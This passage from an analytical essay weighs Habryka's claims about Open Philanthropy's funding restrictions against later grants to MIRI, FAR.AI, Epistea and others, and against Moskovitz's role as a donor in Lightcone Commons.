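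Epistea also received two grants totaling $326,630 for ILIAD Odyssey, a conference on theoretical alignment research, according to a March 2025 record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*. Habryka had mainly been thinking of Epistea's community projects in Prague, not a conference. Still, the grants are evidence against his broader claim that an organization with the wrong associations couldn't get funding for its other work, however good that work was. They are somewhat weaker evidence if the money came from a donor other than Good Ventures.

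Rethink Priorities is a better counterexample to that claim. Habryka had written that Open Philanthropy couldn't fund organizations that worked on AI sentience. Rethink Priorities worked on digital minds as well as shrimp and insects, and in 2025 it still received large grants for global health. Habryka had allowed for occasional exceptions when the unwelcome work was a small part of an organization's work, and he thought the problem was worst in work on the long-term future. His description may fit AI safety groups better than charities in general.

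ARC should not have been grouped with the others, because Habryka attributed its lack of funding to a conflict of interest between Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. He thought ARC had been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money and could probably have had it otherwise. Muehlhauser confirmed in November 2024 that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would do so again, depending on factors such as whether ARC could use more money. Cotra has since left Coefficient Giving, so that conflict no longer exists.

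Habryka had counted FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, among the few good organizations that Open Philanthropy had funded recently, but he doubted that it could get more money for some of its projects, such as its shared office in Berkeley. He also had the impression that FAR.AI resented pressure from Open Philanthropy to spend less time on research and more on bringing people into the field. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving among its main supporters, and planned to expand its research and field-building. Its relationship with the funder survived, but the funding doesn't show whether FAR.AI could ignore the funder's advice.

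The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, so Habryka's claim about it can't be tested further. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other valuable things to do and that many more funders now made similar grants. Some of the grants they liked best were also legally awkward or risky for the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The managers, who included Habryka, didn't blame Open Philanthropy for the closure. The manager who wrote the closure announcement admitted to having gradually begun to consider only what the Centre could comfortably handle. Habryka had accused Open Philanthropy's staff of something similar, though the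 Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller and had no billionaire in charge.

Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly to the right of center was too broad. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures' restrictions were fuzzy but much narrower than that. He said other donors had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, available for right-of-center work on AI risk. His team had spent years looking for projects, he said, and had found only a few good enough. Habryka thought the team hadn't met most of the people who could do such work. He knew of one or two projects that did get funded, and thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them.

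MIRI, which headed the list, has since received Moskovitz's $10 million. Counting Redwood and Epistea, at least three organizations on the list have received money from Moskovitz or with Open Philanthropy's support. These later grants rule out a permanent ban on everyone Habryka named, but he may still have been right about mid-2024. The technical safety team's grants more than tripled in 2025, and a group that couldn't get funded under the smaller budget might easily have been funded under the larger one.

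### An unconfirmed claim about blocked policy work

One commenter who replied to Habryka's list made a more serious accusation, claiming to have seen Open Philanthropy try to "block or restrain" several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. This commenter was less bothered than Habryka by funders who play politics, and didn't much mind Open Philanthropy dropping parts of the rationality community.

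The commenter named no project, person or date, and nobody has confirmed the claim. The commenter expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the people involved were inexperienced and might do more harm than good. The case of the Center for AI Policy suggests that funders did have such worries about newcomers to politics. The comment also doesn't make clear whether Open Philanthropy was supposed to have threatened the group's funding or only tried to talk it out of meeting a senator.

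The same commenter said that people close to Open Philanthropy felt they had to check with others before saying or doing anything, and that it was much safer to criticize action than inaction. The commenter accepted that some of the gatekeeping might have prevented harm, and thought the blocking had become less severe over time. Even if all of this is true, the people affected were trying to influence policy rather than criticizing their funder.

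### Moskovitz's money on Habryka's platform

Habryka's own case was the best test of his footnote about Moskovitz. By 2026 he had spent two years telling people that Moskovitz's money was doing harm and that Moskovitz cared too much about his own reputation. If Moskovitz held public criticism against people indefinitely, Habryka should have been one of the last people he would work with.

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a new platform on which donors can share applications, take advice from evaluators and split the cost of grants. He tentatively listed Moskovitz as a donor of about $5 million in the first round, with $10 million planned over the first year if that round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. The evaluators included Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka, three of the most persistent critics of Open Philanthropy's views on AI or its grantmaking.

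Moskovitz doesn't have to take their advice. Donors rank the evaluators they trust, bring their own, or pick projects themselves, and they keep control of their money. When two donors want to fund the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and both want to fund a $150,000 project, Tallinn pays $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If only Tallinn wants it, Moskovitz pays nothing, but he can't stop Tallinn from funding it.

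This arrangement addresses part of Moskovitz's 2024 complaint, because he can refuse to pay for platforms for people he loathes. But he can't avoid being listed as a donor in a round that funds such a person, which would be a strange risk to take if he still cared about his reputation as much as Habryka claimed.

Lightcone also earns a fee from his participation. It charges donors 3% on top of their grants, which would be $150,000 on $5 million, though it gives discounts to large donors. That is a small fraction of what Open Philanthropy used to recommend for Lightcone each year, and it pays for a service, so it isn't a renewal of Lightcone's old funding.

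Moskovitz may have changed his mind about the rationality community, or he may have decided that, with so much money to give away, he could use more advice from people who disagree with his usual advisers. Two years of harsh public criticism didn't stop him from planning to put millions of dollars through Habryka's platform. It is still unclear whether Coefficient Giving's staff could recommend a grant to Lightcone itself and have Good Ventures pay it.
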